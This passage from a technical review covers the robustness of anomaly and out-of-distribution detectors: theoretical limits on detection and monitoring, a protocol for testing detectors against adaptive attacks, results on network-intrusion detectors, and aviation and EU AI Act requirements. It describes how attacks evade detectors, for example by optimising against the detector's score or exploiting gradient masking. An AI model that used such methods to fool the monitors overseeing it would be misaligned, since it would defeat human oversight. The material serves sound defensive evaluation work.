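2. If it rejects the input, search within ε/2 for an input that it accepts, and return the answer for that one.

Suppose an attacker has moved an image by at most ε/2. Any input that the search finds is at most another ε/2 away, so it lies within ε of the original. The detector accepts that input and is robust within this distance, so its answer is correct. The search always finds an input, because the original image is within ε/2 of the altered one. The same reasoning explains why an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

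Two points on a line illustrate the factor of two. Suppose one class consists only of the number 0 and the other only of 1. A classifier with a boundary at 0.5 resists changes smaller than 0.5. A detector that rejects everything except exactly 0 and 1 resists changes smaller than 1, though it would be useless if normal inputs varied at all.

The construction is a way to check whether a claim is plausible. It is not a practical classifier, because searching for an accepted input is usually intractable when the model is a neural network. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. Later attacks broke many of these detectors completely.

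The layer-inconsistency detector shows how the check works. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the system accepted and correctly classified 88.7% of unaltered images, and it handled 99.3% of images altered by PGD against the classifier alone. If that were the worst attack at 8/255, the system would be robust on at least 88% of images, which would imply a classifier with 88% robust accuracy at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best such accuracy without extra training data was about 79%. The high score was therefore a reason to try a stronger attack, and the end-to-end attack reduced it to between 20.7% and 23.4%.

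The theorem also shows how to build a detector from a classifier. If the classifier is robust at ε/2, then a detector that rejects any input with a differently classified neighbour within ε/2 is robust at ε. Certified classifiers make this practical, because the detector can reject whatever the classifier fails to certify. Tramèr reports that a certified detector of adversarial inputs, published by Sheikholeslami and colleagues in 2021, had a provable error on CIFAR-10 within 3% of the figure his reduction implies for the best certified classifier.

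The theorem concerns inputs that an attacker has moved away from a known class, so it does not limit the detection of real defects in unaltered images. It also leaves open whether a robust detector might be easier to compute than a robust classifier.

### What normal examples cannot reveal

Detectors have limits even when nobody is attacking them. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove one in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper. They show that if normal and anomalous inputs may overlap freely, no algorithm trained only on normal data is guaranteed to approach the best possible detector for whatever anomalies appear, even as its training data grow.

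Suppose normal readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of all future readings will be anomalous. In one factory, the anomalies lie between 0.5 and 1, and the best detector rejects everything above 0.5 and is wrong 25% of the time. In another, the anomalies lie between 2 and 3, and the best detector makes no errors. The training data look the same in both factories, so the algorithm has to treat readings between 0.5 and 1 the same way in both. Its error rate in at least one factory will therefore be at least 12.5 percentage points above the best possible, however much normal data it has.

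Fang and colleagues find that anomaly detection can be impossible to learn even when normal and anomalous data do not overlap. They prove that, in this setting, detectors based on fully connected networks can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but the result concerns datasets that grow without limit, so it guarantees nothing for a training set of practical size. Fang and colleagues conclude that no single algorithm will work everywhere, but they identify favourable cases, such as anomalies that differ clearly from normal images in both content and style.

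Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach more hopeful conclusions by relaxing the definition of learnability. They let the algorithm determine from the data it has seen when it has enough (non-uniform learnability), rather than requiring one sample size that is enough in every permitted case (uniform learnability).

| What is known about the inputs | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
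|---|---|---|
| Normal and anomalous inputs do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than τ separates them | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and one group has a sufficiently smooth density | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and the normal region is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| As above, and the normal data have a density | Yes | No, even if the region has a limited size |

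An example helps explain the first row. Suppose normal readings either fill the interval from 0 to 1 or take only a billion fixed values within it, in which case anything between those values is an anomaly. A thousand readings would almost certainly look the same in both cases, so the detector could not determine whether to accept values between the fixed ones. Collecting more readings would not solve this, because there could always be even more fixed values.

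A gap removes this difficulty. The algorithm can accept any input within τ of a training example and reject everything else. It then never accepts an anomaly, and its false alarms decline as training examples fill the normal region. This algorithm is essentially a distance detector, so the result supports that design if the gap exists and the engineer knows its width. However, the algorithm may need too many examples. Dividing each feature's range from 0 to 1 into steps of 0.1 gives 10 boxes for one feature and 10 billion for ten, although real data usually occupy far fewer.

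Such a detector also has a simple certificate, because the distance to the nearest example has a Lipschitz constant of 1, meaning it can change by no more than the input does. The certificate no longer holds for changes to the pixels if a network first turns the image into features, since the network can magnify a small change. PGD defeated the few-shot detector built on DINOv2 in this way.

### Correct examples and labelled errors

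Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study a related problem for text. In their setup, a "language" is the set K of all true statements, and a language model produces a set G of statements. The detector sees the members of K one by one and can check whether a statement belongs to G. It must eventually settle on the right answer about whether G contains any statement outside K.

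They prove that this is possible exactly when the detector could work out which language K is from a known list of candidates, an old problem that is unsolvable for most lists. Suppose K is either all whole numbers or the whole numbers up to some unknown limit, and G contains all whole numbers. After seeing every number up to 50, the detector cannot know whether 51 is outside K or has just not appeared yet. If it concludes that 51 is outside K, the next example may prove it wrong, and the same mistake can recur forever with larger numbers.

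Labelled errors remove the difficulty for every countable list of candidates. If the detector eventually receives every statement with a label "true" or "false", it can report no errors until it receives a false statement that belongs to G, which will eventually happen if such a statement exists.

The theorem's setting resembles that of a one-class anomaly detector, but the theorem does not apply to such a detector directly. It concerns a single verdict on everything a model can produce, without prompts, and the detector succeeds if it is right from some unknown point onwards. An image detector judges one input at a time and may be useful even if it is wrong a few per cent of the time. It can also use distance, as in the case of a known gap, whereas the detector in the theorem has no measure of similarity between statements. Karbasi and colleagues conclude that, in practice, expert-labelled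 errors are essential for detecting false statements. The large gains from synthetic anomalies in image detectors support this conclusion, but they are experimental results and do not follow from the theorem.

### When a correctness flag is harder than the answer

A monitor can have a harder task than the system it watches, even though checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić prove this in *The extended Smale's 9th problem* (2021) for algorithms that solve optimisation problems to a required number of digits. The monitor computes a flag that indicates whether the algorithm's answer is correct. For some classes of inputs, computing the flag is strictly harder than computing the digits. Even with access to exact solutions, no randomised algorithm can guarantee the right flag with a probability above one half.

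*On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that helps explain why. A patient can receive two treatments, at dose rates a₁ and a₂, and the aim is to deliver a total dose of 1 in the shortest time. If both rates are exactly 0.5, it is correct to give either treatment for two units of time, or to split that time between them in any way. If a₂ is even slightly larger than a₁, the only correct answer is to use the second treatment alone.

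Suppose an algorithm returns "two units of the first", and a trusted source gives "two units of the second" to the required precision. If the rates are equal, both answers are right. If a₂ is slightly larger, the algorithm is wrong. A checker that reads the rates digit by digit may receive the same digits and the same trusted answer in both cases, so it cannot determine which flag to return. The correct answer jumps where the rates are equal, much as a verdict jumps at a threshold.

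These are worst-case results about particular mathematical problems whose inputs a computer can read only to finite precision. They do not show how often a monitor will fail on real scans or sensor readings, and many problems do have reliable checks.

They also allow a checker that sometimes declines to answer. Bastounis and colleagues prove that, for their problems, a program can take any time limit and return either a correct answer with a valid explanation or "I don't know". A detector can similarly use a certificate, giving a verdict only if the certified radius covers the perturbation budget. Its verdicts are then stable, though not necessarily correct, and it may have to abstain often. With a threshold of 0.5, L = 10 and a budget of 0.04, it would have to abstain on every score between 0.1 and 0.9.

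## How the robustness of a detector is tested

Few detectors have a useful certificate, so developers usually have to estimate robustness by experiment. A careless experiment can make a fragile detector look robust. The table lists the steps of a sound test in order.

| Step | Wrong conclusion if testers skip it |
|---|---|
| 1. State which changes the test permits | A detector that withstands tiny or impossible changes will withstand realistic ones |
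| 2. Fix the threshold beforehand, on separate normal data | The false-positive rate in the test will hold in use |
| 3. Perturb both normal and anomalous inputs | A detector that resists disguised anomalies also resists forced false alarms |
| 4. Attack the detector's own score | A detector that catches attacks on a classifier is itself hard to evade |
| 5. Use strong searches adapted to the detector | No harmful change exists, because a weak search found none |
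| 6. Check for gradients that merely hide weakness | The detector is robust, because following its gradients leads nowhere |
| 7. Add ordinary corruptions in graded strengths | Resistance to tiny perturbations carries over to fog, blur and new lamps |
| 8. Test kinds of anomaly that were absent from training | A detector that recognises altered versions of known faults will recognise new faults |
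| 9. Report false alarms and misses separately | A high AUROC means few misses at an acceptable number of false alarms |

### Permitted changes and a fixed threshold

A perturbation budget is useful only if the changes it permits could really occur. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) tested four detectors of network attacks. Each detector reads 82 numbers, such as duration and packet size, that describe a flow (an exchange of data between two computers). Attackers control what their own computer sends and when, but not how the victim's computer replies, so Zaro allowed changes to only 42 of these numbers.

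The budget limits the size of each change, measured on a standardised logarithmic scale. At a budget of 0.2, a typical number can roughly double, which an attacker could plausibly achieve by sending data faster or in larger packets. At 0.5, it can grow about fivefold, and Zaro uses that budget only as a stress test.

Altered numbers can also contradict each other. For example, bytes per second must equal total bytes divided by duration, but on average 74% to 93% of the altered flows broke such a relation. Zaro repeated the attacks and restored the relations after every step. The lowest detection rate at budgets up to 0.2 rose from 90.9% to 94.3% for one neural network and fell from 94.6% to 93.2% for another, so the contradictions did not distort the results much. Even a consistent set of numbers may not match any packets that a computer could send.

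Zaro set each threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores of 20,000 normal flows used only for this purpose. On new normal flows from the same period, the false-positive rate was within 0.1 percentage points of the intended 1%. On flows recorded after the training data, it rose to 1.4–1.6% for the three detectors in that test. Setting the threshold on separate data keeps testers from tuning it to the test data, but does not protect against later changes in the traffic.

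### Both directions, and the detector's own score

Zaro perturbed only attack traffic, which tests for an intruder who wants to stay hidden but does not show whether an outsider could flood the operators with false alarms. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) attacks the score in both directions at increasing budgets. Testers should report each direction separately, because a combined figure describes an attacker who can alter every input. In the 2022 re-evaluation, for example, one defence did far better against one-sided attacks than against an attack on both groups of inputs.

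If a detector protects a classifier, an attacker needs an input that the classifier gets wrong and the detector accepts. To find one, the attacker can add the detector's score to the search objective with a weight λ. When λ = 0, the attack targets only the classifier. *TriScore* (2026) reports this kind of test for a detector that combines three scores. The table shows the share of inputs that four image classifiers misclassify without triggering an alarm, with the detector's threshold set for 5% false positives.

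| Classifier | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% | 20.2% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% | 21.6% |

The system with Swin-T is the least safe when the attack takes the detector into account, although it looks the safest when the attack ignores it. The choice of λ matters just as much. At λ = 4 the search probably favors evading the detector so heavily that it seldom fools the classifier, and for RegNet it does less damage than the attack that ignores the detector. A tester who tried only that value would have reached a badly wrong conclusion, even though the attack was nominally adaptive. *TriScore* concludes that its detector is not robust to attackers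 who take it into account.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a search that makes large changes to an image while the classifier still gives the answer the attacker wants. A Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of normal images relative to their usual spread, caught all of these images at a false-positive rate of 5%. When the search included a small penalty for that distance, the detector caught none, and the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time. The same images evaded a copy of the detector fitted to different data, so keeping the exact detector secret would not have helped.

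A fair comparison needs a separate attack for each detector. *Learning to Verify* (2026) does this and, for each evaluation, keeps 1,000 attacks that fooled the classifier. Detection rates from such a sample cover only those attacks, whereas the table above counts every input. Suppose 500 of 1,000 attempts fool a classifier and its detector catches 200 of those 500. The detection rate is 40%, but the whole system fails on 30% of attempts. Readers need both figures to tell whether the classifier or the detector provides the protection.

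### Gradients that hide weakness

Suppose a detector rounds every pixel to one of ten brightness levels before it computes a score. A very small change usually leaves the rounded pixel as it was, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. The search fails, but a pixel close to a rounding boundary can still jump by a whole level after a tiny change. Researchers call this gradient masking. Several results should make a tester suspect it:

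- A search that sees only the detector's scores, or borrows changes computed on another model, does more damage than a search with full access to the gradients.
- One large step does more damage than many small ones.
- A larger budget does less damage than a smaller one, although it permits all the same changes.
- The detector still separates normal from anomalous inputs when the budget is large enough to replace the whole image.

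Each of these signs shows that the search did not find the worst case, but does not prove that gradients are misleading, since too few steps or a poor step size can have the same effect. Another such sign is COBRA's result on carpets, where the AUROC was higher under attack than on unaltered images. A tester who sees one of these signs can switch to a search that needs no gradients, or follow the gradients of a smoother approximation, as Khan and Krawczyk did for their few-shot detector.

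Zaro used a gradient-free search called SimBA, which goes through the numbers it is permitted to change in random order, tries raising and lowering each by the full budget, and keeps a change if the score falls. At a budget of 0.2, a small convolutional network (1D-CNN) detected 97.0% of attack flows after ten steps of projected gradient descent but 90.9% after SimBA, so the gradient search had evidently missed some harmful changes. Part of the difference may come from SimBA's smaller sample (about 2,250 flows per run instead of 14,600), which probably contained a larger share of the rare attacks that the network handles worst. Changes computed on another network did far less damage than those computed directly on the network being tested, as expected if the gradients were informative.

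Two of Zaro's detectors, a random forest and XGBoost, combine many decision trees and have no useful gradients. SimBA can fail on them because its steps can skip the values that evade detection. Suppose a tree ensemble misses an attack only if one number lies between 0.45 and 0.55. With a starting value of 0.6 and a budget of 0.2, SimBA tries 0.4 and 0.8 and misses that range. Zaro therefore added a search that tries values on either side of the trees' cut-offs, and then an exact search that either finds an evasion or proves that none exists within the budget. At a budget of 0.2, the exact search proved that no evasion existed for at least 99.8% of the tested flows for the random forest and 100.0%, after rounding, for XGBoost, so the robustness of these detectors within the permitted changes is not a result of weak attacks.

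### Ordinary corruptions in steps

A new lamp or a dirty lens may change every pixel by far more than a small attack budget allows, so such corruption has to be tested separately. Testers can apply each type at increasing strengths, keep the original threshold, and record false alarms and misses at every strength. Tests with random changes also cannot replace tests with attacks. At a budget of 0.5, Zaro's 1D-CNN detected 96.7% of flows after random changes, but only 22.0% after projected gradient descent.

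Testing a detector only on severe corruption can miss problems that occur under mild corruption. In the runway experiment, the input monitor reduced availability far more under mild noise than under strong noise, because the network could still interpret most of the mildly noisy images that the monitor rejected.

### Resisting small changes and recognising new anomalies

Karunanayake and colleagues arrange changes in the data along two axes. The first covers changes that preserve an input's meaning, from adversarial perturbations through changes of style to changes of domain. The second covers new meanings, from classes that resemble the known ones to classes quite unlike them. A test with small perturbations covers only the region near the start of the first axis and none of the second.

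Suppose a machine's normal reading is 0 and its only known fault gives 10. A detector that raises an alarm above 5 still catches this fault if a disturbance shifts the reading by less than 5, but it misses a new fault that gives −10. A detector that raises an alarm whenever the reading is more than 0.1 away from 0 catches both faults, but a disturbance of 0.2 turns a normal reading into a false alarm. Robustness depends on how far the detector's boundary lies from familiar inputs, while the ability to detect new anomalies depends on where the boundary runs in regions the training data never covered.

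Zaro had planned to use perturbed attacks as a substitute for new ones and included unseen attacks only to confirm that the substitute worked, but it did not. The unseen attacks came from CIC-IDS2017, a public collection of recorded traffic with six usable families of attack. Zaro retrained every detector on normal traffic and five of the families and tested it on the sixth, holding out each family in turn and repeating the process for five random seeds. The table gives the share of attack flows detected at a false-positive rate of about 1%. FT-Transformer is a neural network for tabular data.

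| Attack flows | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known families, unaltered | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Known families, strongest attack with a budget up to 0.2 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| Unseen families, average of six | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |
| Unseen: flooding by one computer | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Unseen: flooding by many computers | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
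| Unseen: scanning for open ports | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Unseen: guessing passwords | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |

On average, the detectors missed between 24% and 77% of the flows from an unseen family. Flooding by many computers was the exception, plausibly because it resembles the single-computer flooding that remained in the training data. When single-computer flooding was the unseen family instead, the resemblance did not help the neural networks, perhaps because single-computer attacks are more varied.

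Robustness was also a poor guide for choosing a detector. XGBoost was as robust as the random forest but caught only about half as many flows from unseen families. FT-Transformer was more robust than the 1D-CNN but slightly worse on unseen families.

Results for a new family could also depend on which flows happened to be in the training sample. The random forest caught more than 80% of unseen port scans with two of the seeds and less than 26% with the other three, so a developer who trained it only once could have reported either result.

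The figures for known attacks are probably too favourable, because flows from the same attack session appeared in both the training and the test data. When Zaro tested three of the detectors on later flows, the gap between robustness and detection of unseen families was still 29 to 62 percentage points. In a second collection of traffic, the gap ranged from 16 to 68 points, and the two tree ensembles detected nearly all the traffic from most unseen families. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the data. Zaro did not test adversarial training, which might change the robustness figures.

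### When the held-out class is not an anomaly

Many image benchmarks create unseen anomalies by holding out one class of a labelled collection. The detector learns from the other classes, without their labels, and should give the held-out class higher scores. The tests with 4, 5 and 7 as the normal digits were similar. Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, show that this design can fail because the held-out class may lie closer to the bulk of the normal images than many normal images do. If cats are the "anomaly", a typical cat may score lower than a dog in an unusual pose.

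The AUROC can then fall to chance or below. Reversing the score does not help when the right direction depends on the class. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.3 for cats and 0.7 for lorries, reversing the score gives 0.7 for cats and 0.3 for lorries. An operator could not tell which direction to use without knowing in advance which kind of anomaly will arrive, and nobody knows that.

Ascárate and colleagues propose a diagnostic called neighbourhood class leakage. For image i, it is the share of the k most similar images that belong to a different class:

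ℓₖ(i) = (number of the k nearest neighbours with a different label) / k

If the five nearest neighbours of a cat image are two cats, two dogs and a frog, its leakage is 0.6, because three of the five belong to other classes. The dataset's leakage is the average over all its images. With ten equally common classes, random labels would give about 0.9. The calculation needs no trained detector, but it needs class labels and a way to measure similarity, such as the distance between pixels or between an autoencoder's codes.

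They also measure how often the preferred direction changes. Of K held-out classes, let n₊ have an AUROC above chance and n₋ one below it, leaving out those close to 0.5. Direction instability is

1 − max(n₊, n₋) / K

It is 0.5 with five classes above chance and five below, and 0.6 with four above, three below and three too close to call.

The table gives results for three image collections, each with ten classes. The last three columns are averages over three standard detectors, which score an image by distance, local density or how easily random splits isolate it. The codes come from a VAE trained on the normal classes.

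| Images | Compared by | Leakage | Classes with AUROC below 0.5 | Classes within 0.05 of chance | Direction instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Pixels | 0.24 | 3% | 7% | 0.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | VAE codes | 0.23 | 23% | 23% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 0.76 | 43% | 13% | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | VAE codes | 0.79 | 50% | 3% | 0.50 |
| Imagenette (photographs) | Pixels | 0.78 | 43% | 43% | 0.63 |
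| Imagenette | VAE codes | 0.84 | 50% | 33% | 0.63 |

Leakage clearly separates the clothing images from the two collections of photographs, but it is less reliable for finer comparisons. On Fashion-MNIST, the VAE codes have slightly lower leakage than the pixels, yet 23% of classes have inverted scores with the codes, compared with 3% with the pixels. Six results from three collections are also too few to establish a cut-off above which a benchmark becomes unusable.

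Ascárate and colleagues argue that a high AUROC on one labelled split may reflect quirks of that split, and does not show that the detector can recognise abnormality in general. This is persuasive when the classes overlap in the features the detector uses. But leakage depends on those features, and a pretrained network may separate cats from dogs far better than raw pixels do. Testers should therefore compute leakage in the features of the detector under test, and report the AUROC for every held-out class as well as the average.

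### False alarms and misses

Suppose every anomaly scores higher than 95% of normal inputs and lower than the other 5%. The AUROC is 0.95, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the detector catches nothing. Zaro's results are similar. For port scans, which were not in its training data, XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.949 but caught only 10% of the flows. Its average AUROC over the unseen families was 0.966, slightly above the random forest's 0.963, but it caught only about half as many flows as the random forest.

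Detectors that learn only from normal traffic had the same weakness. At a 1% false-positive rate, an autoencoder with an average AUROC of 0.90 caught 4.6% of the attack flows, and an isolation forest with an average AUROC of 0.88 caught 10.5%. Zaro explains that normal traffic includes many odd but harmless flows, so an attack has to look stranger than nearly all of them to raise an alarm at that rate.

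A report should state the threshold, the false-positive rate measured on new normal inputs, and the share of anomalies missed, for each kind of anomaly and each training run. If the monitor controls a machine, safety gain and availability cost also show how these errors affect the system.

### What official texts ask for

ISO/IEC 24029 is an international standard on methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of existing methods. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, which prove properties such as the stability of an output within a stated range of inputs. Neither part sets a passing score, so an organisation has to choose how large an input change to test and what error rate to accept.

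The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives more specific guidance in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. Developers should measure a model's performance on the test data and feed the result into the safety assessment. They should verify its stability under expected fluctuations in the input, such as sensor noise, both in ordinary cases and at the edges of the operating conditions. They should also verify its robustness in adverse conditions, using cases such as snow and fog as well as out-of-distribution inputs. Developers should repeat the stability and robustness checks if, for instance, a function approved for one airport is moved to another.

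These objectives set no numerical pass mark. Their wording also does not require an optimised search for worst-case changes, so a developer could test stability with random sensor noise alone. The earlier linear score could pass such a test even though it is vulnerable to worst-case changes. EASA acknowledges that further research is needed to find efficient and practicable ways to meet its objectives.

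EASA is now turning this guidance into rules. It published a proposal on the trustworthiness of AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March 2026, that EASA had not responded to them by September, and that a second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) also took comments until 12 August on a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no human present.

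According to EASA, the aviation proposal responds to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's AI Act. Article 15, in that section, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, but sets no minimum for any of these. The systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and their protection against attack must include, where appropriate, measures against adversarial examples. Providers must state accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them in the instructions for use.

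These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.
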